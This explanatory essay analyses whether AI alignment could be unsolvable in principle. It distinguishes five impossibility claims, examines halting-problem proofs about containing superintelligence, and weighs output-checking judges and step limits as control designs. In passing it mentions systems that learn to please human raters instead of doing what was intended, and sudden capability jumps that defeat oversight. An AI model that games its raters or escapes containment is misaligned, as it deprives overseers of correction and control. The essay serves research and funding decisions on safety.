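# How to put a probability on AI alignment being unsolvable in principle

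## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably act as its designers or humanity intend, or at least not cause a catastrophe. Charities, governments and AI companies fund research on it, partly in the hope that the methods will still work for superhuman systems, which would be far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built such a system yet. Some researchers argue that no method could ever make one reliably safe, while others think the problem is hard but solvable.

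Whether alignment can be solved matters to a foundation with ten million dollars to give. If no solution exists, some or all of the money spent looking for one is wasted. The research could still be useful, because it may make weaker systems safer, and a run of well-documented failures would be a reason not to build stronger ones. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says in its strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that if safety proves essentially unsolvable, its job will be to gather evidence that safety techniques fail and to sound the alarm.

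The worry centres on superhuman systems because people can't easily check work that is beyond them. Anthropic compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has great trouble spotting a grandmaster's. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what current models produce.

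The foundation can't wait for that to change before it spends money, so it needs a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a claim being true. Presumably alignment either has a solution or doesn't, so this probability can't be measured by counting outcomes over repeated trials. Someone with a 10% credence that alignment has no solution should bet on that claim, given what they know, as they would on one ticket in a raffle of ten, and should revise the credence when new evidence arrives.

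### What to ask of an impossibility result

Much of the case for pessimism relies on impossibility results, which are proofs that a stated task has no solution given stated premises. Physicists call them no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) describes one as a formal argument that a set of assumptions conflicts with certain predictions, so that at least one assumption must be given up. The proof doesn't show which one. A task proved impossible may therefore still be possible if one of the premises can be dropped in practice.

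For any such result, we can ask whether the proof is valid, whether its premises describe real AI systems, and whether it rules out what we need.

Validity is usually the easiest to settle, though some cases remain unclear. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results that bear on AI and marks whether each has a proof. It marks the classic results of logic and voting theory as proven, and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target, as unproven. It marks the uncontrollability of AI, the entry closest to the present question, as proven, but notes that the proof isn't rigorous and holds "under degenerate conditions". Yampolskiy made the uncontrollability argument himself, so these qualifications don't come from an opponent of it.

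Premises cause more trouble. *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) states that nobody should accept the conclusion of a deduction that rests on wrong, ill-defined, questionable or circular assumptions. The conclusion may still be true, but that deduction doesn't support it. The "no free lunch" theorems on Brcic and Yampolskiy's list have valid proofs but are easy to read too much into. They establish that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible learning problem is equally likely. In practice some algorithms do far better than others, because the problems people face have structure.

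*Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* (2015) makes the related point that certain striking theorems in physics lose their force when applied to systems people can build. The same check applies to AI, because a premise about idealised computers, or about every conceivable program, may not fit the machines engineers would build.

It's easy to forget to ask whether an impossibility result rules out something anyone needs. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) gives an example. In the mid-1990s, the US Forest Service had to decide how people could use parts of the Shoshone National Forest, where an oil and gas lease was under consideration. New rules required it to involve the oil company, local industries and government units, which disagreed. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem seems to be a problem for this kind of consultation. It shows that with three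 or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into one collective ranking meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that no single voter dictates the result. Yet the Forest Service kept consulting, and its plans became more sustainable.

The Service could get around Arrow's theorem by questioning a premise or by changing the goal. The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, but the environmental statement the law required put the options in a natural order. If each party's support falls away on either side of its favourite, majority voting among an odd number of voters produces a winner. The Service could also aim for less than a perfectly democratic ranking rule, because it only needed a plan that the parties would think fair enough not to challenge. Freeborn and colleagues compare the theorem's assumptions to the dials on a combination lock,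 and Arrow's proof to showing that one combination doesn't open it.

Freeborn and colleagues contrast Arrow's theorem with Bell's, whose premises physicists mostly treat as ones they can't give up. Bell's theorem rules out a broad class of theories in which particles carry definite local properties all along. An impossibility result about AI could turn out to be like either theorem.

In AI safety, the goal ruled out is often certainty, while the goal needed is reliability. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the impossibility results from logic deny 100% guarantees of security. People fly in aircraft without such guarantees. It is harder to say how small the remaining risk would have to be in a system that could cause a global catastrophe, but showing that the risk isn't zero doesn't show that it is too high. A result that fails on any of the three counts is not evidence that alignment is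 impossible, but its failure isn't evidence that alignment is solvable either.

### How the probability reaches the money

Funders who compare very different problems often use the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, defines the three factors as quantities (and calls the first two scale and solvability). Importance is the good done per percentage of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is cost-effectiveness. Suppose a full solution is worth 1,000 units of good, so each 1% of it is worth 10, and a 1% rise in resources solves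 0.05% of the problem. If the field spends $100 million a year, another $1 million is a 1% rise and does 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5 units of good.

Because the factors multiply, a zero in any one of them makes the product zero. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health and whose causes only a tiny number of research institutes tackle. It would be a superb place to put money, except that many scientists believe it is very hard to solve. The same reasoning applies to alignment, where the stakes are higher. If alignment has no solution, the tractability of looking for one is zero, however important the problem is. Nobody knows whether a solution exists, but the framework uses expected values, so 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as solving a tenth of it for sure. A funder can therefore calculate how much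 a credence in unsolvability lowers tractability.

### From easy to impossible

Anthropic's 2023 statement divides the possible difficulty of building safe advanced AI, from very easy to impossible, into three groups of scenarios. In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and Anthropic describes this as "simply an empirical fact" about systems broadly more capable than humans.

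Alignment could be unsolvable as an empirical fact without anyone ever proving it, so refuting every published impossibility proof wouldn't reduce the probability of this to zero. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so a funder can take only limited reassurance from well-behaved models today.

In 2023 Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard alignment might be, with five marks labelled trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P vs NP, and impossible. P vs NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, and it has been open since Stephen Cook framed it in 1971. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) estimates the effort these marks represent, but it uses rough figures from language models, so only the orders of magnitude should be trusted.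 Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. P vs NP has so far taken only 3,000 to 6,000, and alignment between 3,600 and 27,000.

The scale of difficulty places P vs NP beyond Apollo, which is a little odd because P vs NP has taken only about a thousandth of the labour. According to the essay, past Apollo the graph no longer measures work but how much a problem depends on new ideas that money can't readily buy. At "Impossible", neither labour nor ideas would help. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, used the same marks in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He thinks it is still very possible that alignment is about as hard as Apollo, and is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P vs NP, though he says it could be close.

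Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) replaces the historical analogies with techniques. It defines each level by the techniques that would be enough to align transformative AI, roughly AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing: scaled-up systems behave sensibly unless someone trains them towards a bad goal |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's outputs and training favours what they prefer |
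| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which AI systems supply extra feedback to cover cases that human ratings miss |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI tools help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, with aligned AI systems also researching better ways to oversee |
| 6 | Oversight plus advanced interpretability, meaning tools that look inside a system for signs of deception |
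| 7 | Experiments on contained but potentially catastrophic systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because the dangerous behaviour appears too suddenly or too late for experiments |
| 9 | A new kind of AI, because nobody can align deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's systems |
| 10 | Nothing: aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle |

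The ordering is Martin's own guess. He sees the steps as unequal, with big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. From level 4 upwards, he assumes that a system with perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to please the raters rather than do what they intended. From level 8, he assumes a "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's name for a sudden gain in capability that makes earlier alignment methods useless. In 2023, Martin put the techniques then in use between levels 2 and 3.

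Level 10 is a different type of claim from levels 1 to 9. Each of those levels names something that would work, so someone who moves from level 4 to level 8 has become more pessimistic about cost and time without saying anything about whether a solution exists. Martin's scale also concerns AI strong enough to reduce the overall danger, for instance by doing alignment research or by preventing the construction of something worse, while his entry for level 10 concerns superintelligence. A superintelligence might therefore be impossible to align even if level 4 methods suffice for a weaker system that helps people avoid building it. Martin reports that Leike and colleagues know of no alignment method that scales indefinitely and think they need only one good enough for a system that can automate alignment research.

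The dispute continues in 2026. In January Leike wrote that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", though he still counts aligning superintelligence as unsolved. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. In November Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that building superintelligence with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong", but he made no claim about what better methods could do.

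To turn these disagreements into a probability, we first need to specify the claim, because "alignment is impossible" can mean at least five different things. We then consider the arguments for impossibility and the reasons to think a solution exists. The arguments for impossibility draw on the halting problem (a limit on what programs can work out about other programs), the amount of computation required, the limits of finite testing, and the difficulty of controlling something more capable than oneself. Past impossibility results help show what such proofs usually rule out, and mathematicians have long practice in judging unproved conjectures. We combine all of this into a single probability that alignment is impossible, then use it to lower our estimate of tractability, which affects what to fund.

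## Stating exactly what is claimed to be impossible

Two people who agree on every fact about AI can still give very different probabilities that alignment is impossible if they have different claims in mind. Five such claims are common enough to name.

The universal-checker claim is that no procedure can judge correctly, for every possible AI system, whether it is safe. If the claim is true, nobody can write a program for regulators that reads the code of any submitted AI system and prints "safe" or "unsafe" without ever being wrong. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a proof along these lines in 2021.

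The guarantee claim is that nobody can certify any superhuman system as safe before it is switched on, even if inspectors have only one finished system to assess and can study it for as long as they like.

The construction claim is that no method people could carry out, even with unlimited time, would yield a reliably safe superhuman system. If it is true, governments could ban superhuman AI for ten thousand years while the best researchers of each generation worked on alignment, and the researchers would still have no method that works.

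The existence claim is that no reliably safe superhuman system is possible, no matter who or what builds it. If this is true, even a superhuman system designed to be safe by a civilisation a million years ahead of ours would not be reliably safe.

The deadline claim is that nobody will build a reliably safe superhuman system before somebody builds an unsafe one. It would be true if a company switched on an unsafe system in 2035 and researchers needed until 2050 to work out a safe design.

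From here on, alignment is "unsolvable in principle" if the construction claim is true, and "practically intractable" if people could solve it but not with the time and resources they will have. More money or a longer delay can help with a practically intractable problem but not an unsolvable one.

### Which claims follow from which

If no safe system is possible, no method can produce one, so the existence claim implies the construction claim. The reverse doesn't hold, because a safe design might exist that people are unable to find. With unlimited time, people could write out every possible program in order and would eventually reach the safe one. But they would also need to recognize it, and trying the others could be fatal. So a method counts only if people who follow it end up knowing which system to run.

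If somebody builds an unsafe superhuman system, the construction claim implies the deadline claim, because no method for building a safe one can come first. (This ignores the chance that a company builds a safe one by luck, without a method.) If nobody ever builds an unsafe one, there is no deadline to miss, so the deadline claim is false. The deadline claim doesn't imply the construction claim, because a safe design could be possible but arrive fifteen years late.

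The universal-checker claim implies none of these three, because engineers can stick to designs they know how to analyse rather than judge arbitrary programs. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe, which people can verify from its source code with today's tools. Despite its title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that hardness results limit the prospects for a general certifying procedure but don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. The tic-tac-toe example shows that the inference is invalid, but since the program is far from superhuman in the relevant sense, it leaves open whether anyone can check a superhuman system.

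The guarantee claim doesn't imply the other three either. No doctor can certify that a newborn will never kill anyone, yet almost all newborns grow up without doing so. Similarly, people could build a safe superhuman system by a sound method even if no one could prove beforehand that it would be safe.

In the other direction, the construction claim implies the guarantee claim. If inspectors could certify even one superhuman system from its code alone, people with unlimited time could write out programs, inspect them without running them, and build one that passed, so the construction claim would be false.

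These relations put the probabilities in order. A claim can't be more probable than something it implies, because whenever the first is true the second is true as well. If we take it for granted that somebody will build an unsafe superhuman system, then

P(existence) ≤ P(construction) ≤ P(deadline).

The construction claim supports the deadline claim less strongly if unsafe systems might not get built. Someone who gives the construction claim a 10% probability, and thinks there is an 80% chance that unsafe systems get built whether or not that claim is true, must give the deadline claim at least 0.8 × 10% = 8%.

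An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a forecaster divides her uncertainty into 100 equally likely cases. In 2 of them, no safe superhuman system is possible. In 8 more, one is possible but people can't reach it. She assumes that somebody builds an unsafe system in all 10 of these cases. In the other 90, people could build a safe one given enough time, but in 40 of those an unsafe system comes first. She accepts the proof that no universal checker exists, but reserves 5 of the 100 cases for the possibility that it doesn't apply to real machines. She also thinks that certifying a superhuman system is probably hopeless.

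| Claim | Cases in which it is true |
|---|---|
| Universal-checker | 95 |
| Guarantee | 70 |
| Deadline | 50 |
| Construction | 10 |
| Existence | 2 |

If asked whether alignment is impossible, she could answer 95%, 10% or 2% without contradicting herself, depending on which claim was meant. A funder who heard "95%" and cancelled a research programme would be relying on the wrong row. The row for the deadline claim also needs some care, because alignment is practically intractable in 40 of its 50 cases, and the money might have made a difference in those.

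### In principle and in practice

The word "impossible" makes these claims easy to mix up. In *On Doing the Impossible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who helped start MIRI and is one of the best-known pessimists about AI, distinguished two uses of the word. It can mean that there is a mathematical proof of impossibility from specified axioms, or just "I can't see any way to do that". He admitted that all his own uses had been of the second kind.

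Yudkowsky argues that proofs of impossibility need a domain that people understand. We understand gears, so we can prove that no arrangement of them makes a perpetual motion machine. When people are confused about a domain, their failure to find a solution may be due to the confusion. Yudkowsky once thought a precise understanding of intelligence was impossible, but after some years of work he came to think it was only very hard. His account covers only his own changes of mind and leaves out the problems that stayed hopeless. A long, fruitless search by many able people is still some evidence of impossibility, but it is much weaker evidence than a proof and should change a credence by less.

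A companion essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, uses "impossible" in both senses within a few paragraphs. Yudkowsky writes that building a friendly AI is "not truly impossible", then declares it impossible. He can't judge whether it is humanly impossible, or impossible for him in particular. In the terms used here, he rejected the existence claim and was undecided about the construction claim.

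Yudkowsky had become far gloomier by the time of *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be lethal. Even so, he states there that none of it is about anything being impossible in principle. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to a change in how neural networks process signals. Most networks used a complicated, fragile function called the sigmoid for decades before researchers discovered that a trivially simple one, which replaces negative numbers with zero and had been available all along, works much better.

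Yudkowsky worries about having to find such things before a deadline and on the "first critical try", when a mistake kills everyone. His view therefore strongly supports the deadline claim but counts against the existence claim. His remark is slightly less decisive on the construction claim than it looks. He says alignment is not beyond human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries, whereas the construction claim allows unlimited time but no second attempt after a fatal one. He describes unlimited time with a single critical try as a terrible challenge, but he doesn't call it impossible.

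Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's distinction and says he is looking for the kind of impossibility that can be proved. He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in it, and that nobody has published a rigorous argument that controlling advanced AI is possible. This is fair, but the lack of a proof that the problem is solvable doesn't prove that it is unsolvable.

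### What "solvable in principle" means

People who claim that alignment is solvable in principle can be just as vague. In *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, Remmelt Ellen (2025) asked them to explain each term in the claim. Ellen, who coordinates AI Safety Camp and has raised the possibility that the control problem is unsolvable, complained that researchers usually assert solvability in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy, such as that humans can align with other humans.

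Commenters disagreed about what "in principle" means. One took it to mean that a solution exists among possible mathematical objects, whether or not humans can find it. When Remmelt pressed, the commenter narrowed this to something that could run on a computer in the physical world, which is close to a denial of the existence claim. Another thought alignment was solvable in principle if some logically possible world contains a solution, even if people could only have reached that world had Abraham Lincoln not been assassinated in 1865. On this reading, alignment would be unsolvable in principle only if the idea of a solution were self-contradictory. Hardly anyone believes that, but a solution can be logically possible and still be out of reach for any laboratory in this world.

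Remmelt also offered his own definitions:

- AGI is a connected set of artificial components that senses and acts autonomously over many domains. "Autonomously" means that it keeps operating without needing humans or any related species.
- Alignment is, at the minimum, control of those components, as they change over time, so that they don't cause human extinction, with a probability above some high floor that someone can guarantee.
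- Control means feedback loops that detect the AI's effects, model and simulate them, compare them with a reference and correct them.

This standard is modest in some ways, since it requires only a high probability that humanity survives. But the definitions add two requirements. Someone must be able to guarantee the floor, so a system that was in fact very safe would fail if nobody could show it. Safety must also come from feedback loops, so a system that was harmless for some other reason would fail too. A proof that feedback loops can't deliver a guaranteed floor would make alignment unsolvable on Remmelt's terms but leave the construction claim open. His definition of AGI also excludes any superhuman system that depends on people to keep it running.

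### Four choices that change the answer

Someone has to decide what the system must be aligned to. Yampolskiy collected more than thirty published definitions of the control problem and its relatives, from building AIs that won't do "nasty things" to AIs that achieve what we would have wished for after long, hard thought. One that he quotes, by Worley, is mathematical. It uses utility functions, which score each option by how much an agent wants it. An AI system A is aligned with a human or a group H over a set of options X if, for all x and y in X,

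U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

So whenever H likes y at least as much as x, the AI must too. This condition is very demanding, since a single reversed pair among billions breaks it, but an AI that is indifferent between all options meets it easily by giving them all the same score. Worley notes that if H is humanity, there may be no consistent U_H. Aligning an AI with humanity would then be impossible on this definition because of humanity's preferences rather than anything about AI.

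Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) sets a much lower target. Carlsmith defines "complete alignment" as a superintelligence fully sharing the values we would endorse after ideal reflection, and he doesn't think we need this to get the main benefits. His own standard is that people build superintelligent agents, become able to use their main beneficial abilities safely, and avoid a loss of control in which rogue AIs end up dominant. Without the condition about benefits, people could meet this standard by building a superintelligent agent and never using it.

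The acceptable failure rate matters even more. Yampolskiy concludes that the control problem is unsolvable because we can hope for "safer AI" at best, and anything short of 100% safe is not enough when humanity's existence is at risk. Yudkowsky would settle for a powerful system that does its job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Both can be right about what is possible. If the standard is zero risk, we should be nearly certain that alignment is impossible.

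A probability of failure means little without a time period. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance is about 1% over ten years, 10% over a century, and 63% over a thousand years. If the yearly risk stays fixed above zero, a catastrophe eventually becomes practically certain, so permanent safety is impossible. If the yearly risk instead halves every decade, the total risk over all future time is only about 2%. Carlsmith doesn't require permanent safety, and thinks that trying to secure the whole future now is a mistake.

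Finally, a claim of impossibility should specify which systems it covers. Yampolskiy studies what he takes to be the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there would also handle easier cases. That reasoning works for solutions but not for impossibility proofs, since an easier case may be solvable even if the hardest isn't. Carlsmith needs to solve the problem only for a "minimal superintelligence", one just capable enough to count as superintelligent. He expects people to use its help in deciding whether and how to go further, and if it can't find a safe way, people wouldn't have found one on their own.

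The objection is that somebody will build the harder system anyway. Yampolskiy thinks that advancing technology will eventually force us to face the hardest case, and Yudkowsky argues that a weak, safe system doesn't stop a competitor from building a stronger one soon afterwards. Carlsmith accepts that solving the problem in his sense isn't enough to prevent a later loss of control. These points affect whether the world stays safe, and therefore how much a solution is worth, but they don't make the first safe system impossible.

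We take the lenient option each time. Alignment counts as solvable if people could build at least one kind of superhuman system that does useful work with a low chance of catastrophe, say under 1%, over its working life. Stricter standards should give a higher probability that alignment is impossible.

### How impossibility theorems differ

Readers have to work out which claim a published theorem supports. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort the theorems they survey into five groups by the mechanism that produces the limit. They trace nearly all of them to a mismatch in size, such as between a finite amount of experience and the infinite number of theories that fit it.

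| Mechanism | Source of the limit | Example | Claim it bears on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite proofs and programs can't settle every question, especially questions about themselves | Turing's proof that some questions about programs have no general answering procedure | Universal-checker and guarantee |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same data | Behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone wanted an outcome or blundered into it | Guarantee |
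| Induction | Limited experience fits many different rules | The no free lunch theorems | Guarantee |
| Trade-offs | No option does best on every goal at once | Arrow's theorem on voting | Existence, if the target contains conflicting goals |
| Intractability | The answer takes too much memory, computing power or human effort to reach | Some functions that a deep neural network computes efficiently need an enormous shallow one | Deadline |

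The last column follows from the definitions of the five claims and is not taken from Brcic and Yampolskiy. Results based on deduction, indistinguishability and induction mostly limit what an observer can know about a system. Only trade-off theorems can show directly that nothing meets a description, and only when the description includes requirements that can't all be met together.

Brcic and Yampolskiy describe intractability as the line between what is possible in principle and what is practically impossible. They divide it into limits on how the resources needed grow with the size of a problem, limits from physics, and limits on human understanding. Unlimited time would remove many of these obstacles but not a physical cap on memory, so a strong enough result about such a cap could support the construction claim. Brcic and Yampolskiy say the known physical limits are mostly quite loose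 or specific.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also classify theorems by domain. Symbolic results concern formal mathematical models, while data results concern systems that learn about the world from observations. Turing's result is symbolic, and today's leading AI systems learn from data, so applying his result to them takes an extra step. They regard the deductive results as the most damning for AI safety, but think probabilistic guarantees are attainable.

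### A test for arguments that switch claims

A reader can spot an argument that proves one claim and concludes another by comparing what the theorem rules out with what the conclusion rules out. Each will usually rule out a checker, a certificate, a method, a system or a date. If both rule out the same thing, the reader can then compare the target, the failure rate, the period and the class of systems. If anything has changed, the reader can look for the sentence meant to justify the change, and try to describe a case where the theorem holds but the conclusion is false. If they can describe one that no premise excludes, the argument hasn't established its conclusion.

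*The Alignment Trap* (2025) names its barriers separately, which makes it easy to identify what each one claims is impossible. "Can't Check It" is about a checker for safe systems, while "Can't Find It" and "Can't Learn It" are about methods for producing them. These claims need to be judged separately, and difficulty in finding a safe system wouldn't show that none exists.

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) argues that universal approximators, systems that can imitate any function in a very broad class as closely as anyone likes, can't be made safe. From this it concludes that every computational approach to AI safety fails, with "no computational escape routes". To extend the result from universal approximators to all of computing, the paper claims that methods such as Constitutional AI require universal approximation because constitutions are complex.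 But we can describe a system that follows its constitution in the situations it meets without being able to imitate every function in the class. Unless a further premise excludes that system, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

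## Checking the arguments from the halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers stops almost at once, while one that prints "hello" again and again never does. For some programs, nobody knows whether they stop. For example, a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and nobody has found an odd one. Whether a program that tries each odd number in turn and stops at the first perfect one would ever stop is an open problem in mathematics.

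The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can tell, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists, and several researchers have since used his result to argue that nobody can make advanced AI safe.

### Why no program can decide halting

The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction.

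1. Suppose somebody has written a program H. Given the text of any program and any input, H prints "halts" or "runs forever" after a finite time, and it is always right.
2. We use H to write another program, G. Given the text of a program p, G runs H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text. If H prints "halts", G goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", G stops.
3. We run G on its own text. If H prints "halts" for this case, G loops forever. If H prints "runs forever", G stops.
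4. H is wrong in both cases, so H can't exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up her own book and does the opposite of the prediction.

The halting problem is an undecidable yes-or-no question, which means that no procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. The proof rules out every program H that would solve the problem, however sophisticated, so a superhuman system couldn't write one either. The proof assumes that programs run on Turing machines, which are idealised computers with a finite list of rules and an unlimited tape for memory.

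In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check by counting.

The proof turns the halting problem into each such question. For example, the question might be whether a program ever prints "yes". To find out whether a program M halts, we write a new program that runs M silently and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when M halts, so a procedure that could always tell whether a program prints "yes" would also solve the halting problem.

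### From halting to harm

In their version of the proof, Manuel Alfonseca and five other computer scientists replaced printing "yes" with harming people. They posted it as a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), and published it in a journal under the same title five years later (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021).

The argument starts from the assumption that somebody has a perfect harm-checker, which takes a program and its input and reports whether running the program on that input would harm humans. Somebody could then write a program that runs an arbitrary computation T and, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. T itself is harmless because it has no contact with the outside world, so the whole program harms people exactly when T halts. A perfect harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem, and since no program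 can do that, no perfect harm-checker exists.

To apply the halting problem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that the state of the world could supply it with any input. They define containment as a control strategy that stops the machine from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise, and they conclude that containment is "incomputable".

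The proof about harm-checkers is valid. The step to superintelligence is weaker, because a system that can run any program need not run dangerous ones or act on what they produce. For example, a program could simulate any program it is given until that program halts, then discard the result and print "done". Such a program can run any other, and if simulation alone is harmless, as the proof assumes, we know it is safe.

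Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) made a similar point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER added that engineers could in principle build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and that even a highly capable AI wouldn't need to, because the problems people want solved aren't arbitrary.

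This reply needs one qualification, because the proof uses a single harmful program and varies only its input. So even for one fixed program, there may be no procedure that predicts, for every input, whether it will do harm. But we can refuse to build that program without those predictions, because we can see that some inputs lead to harm.

The proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A closed machine with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states. If it runs for more steps than that, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A checker with enough extra memory to count the steps can therefore decide halting for every such machine. The contradiction disappears because G has to contain the checker, which needs more memory than any machine it checks. This method works only in principle, because for a machine with a million bits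 the checker would have to count to 2^1,000,000 steps.

The demand for a perfect verdict matters even more. The harm-checker must judge every program and never wrongly call one safe or harmful. Someone who wants to build one safe system can use a checker that rejects everything it can't prove safe. Such a checker rejects many harmless programs, but a developer whose design is rejected can write a simpler one. This wouldn't meet Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment, because it sometimes stops a machine that would have done no harm. But it would keep people safe, and it would be useful if it approved even one superhuman system.

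The 2021 journal version concedes much of this. The preprint's abstract calls containment impossible in principle, while the journal abstract calls only "total containment" impossible. The journal version also explains that the result means no single algorithm handles every case, and that in the best case people would have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful. That fits the standard set earlier, under which a risk below 1% is acceptable.

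Alfonseca and colleagues still doubt that looking at restricted classes of programs will help. They argue that superintelligent machines will use general-purpose programming languages, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as input, because they will need to in order to work on problems like epidemics and poverty. The point about languages is weak, since the two-line program that prints "I am not dangerous" can be written in any of them. The point about the world is more serious. Checking a chess program requires only the rules of chess, whereas checking an AI that manages an epidemic requires a definition of harm and a model of how people and viruses behave. That is a good reason to expect difficulty, but it doesn't depend on the halting problem being undecidable.

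Alfonseca and colleagues also compare the task to finding "busy beavers", the machines that write the most symbols before stopping among all those with a given number of internal states. The best five-state machine they cite runs for 47,176,870 steps. They think it reasonable to assume that judging a vast superintelligent machine is harder than judging such tiny ones. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. A busy beaver is the most extreme machine of its size, while a program a million lines long can be easy to understand if its author wrote it to be. They themselves note that people can still settle the undecidable question for a given number of states, although the methods must become more complex without limit as that number grows.

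### Systems built to halt

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, and take this as a reason not to start with one. They first argued this in a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, and developed the argument in the 2025 paper. A developer could instead begin with a few components known to have the desired property and combine them only in ways known to preserve it. Infinitely many systems can be built this way, and all of them have the property.

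Their main example is a neural network that performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, on each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, a tester could in principle try all 2^L of them.

A less demanding design checks the network's outputs rather than the network itself. A separate "judge" program examines each output before release, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless stock reply. Whatever the network does, none of its outputs are released without the judge's approval. The network has to halt, because otherwise the judge might never receive an output to examine.

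The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining a judge is the main practical difficulty because it has to capture what people value. A judge that approves outputs one at a time could also miss the combined harm of a series of outputs that each look innocent. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that being able to decide whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned, and that a developer could use the same method to build a provably misaligned system.

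An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly as it plans and acts, so the agent may still run forever even if each call halts. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty for running time that eventually outweighs any reward.

The counter is essential because a guarantee of halting isn't enough to make safety decidable. A program could take a number n, run an arbitrary computation T for n steps, and do harm if T has finished by then. This program halts for every n, but it is safe for every n only if T never finishes, so deciding whether it is safe means solving the halting problem. Melo and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that a guarantee of halting makes alignment and other properties decidable. Their argument does work with a fixed limit on the number of steps, since a system that stops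 after a billion steps can read only a limited amount of input.

### Finite machines and self-modification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that this escape fails. The argument about finite machines uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as twenty computers and the cables that connect them. Trakhtenbrot showed that no procedure can list every logical statement that is true in all finite structures without also listing some that are not.

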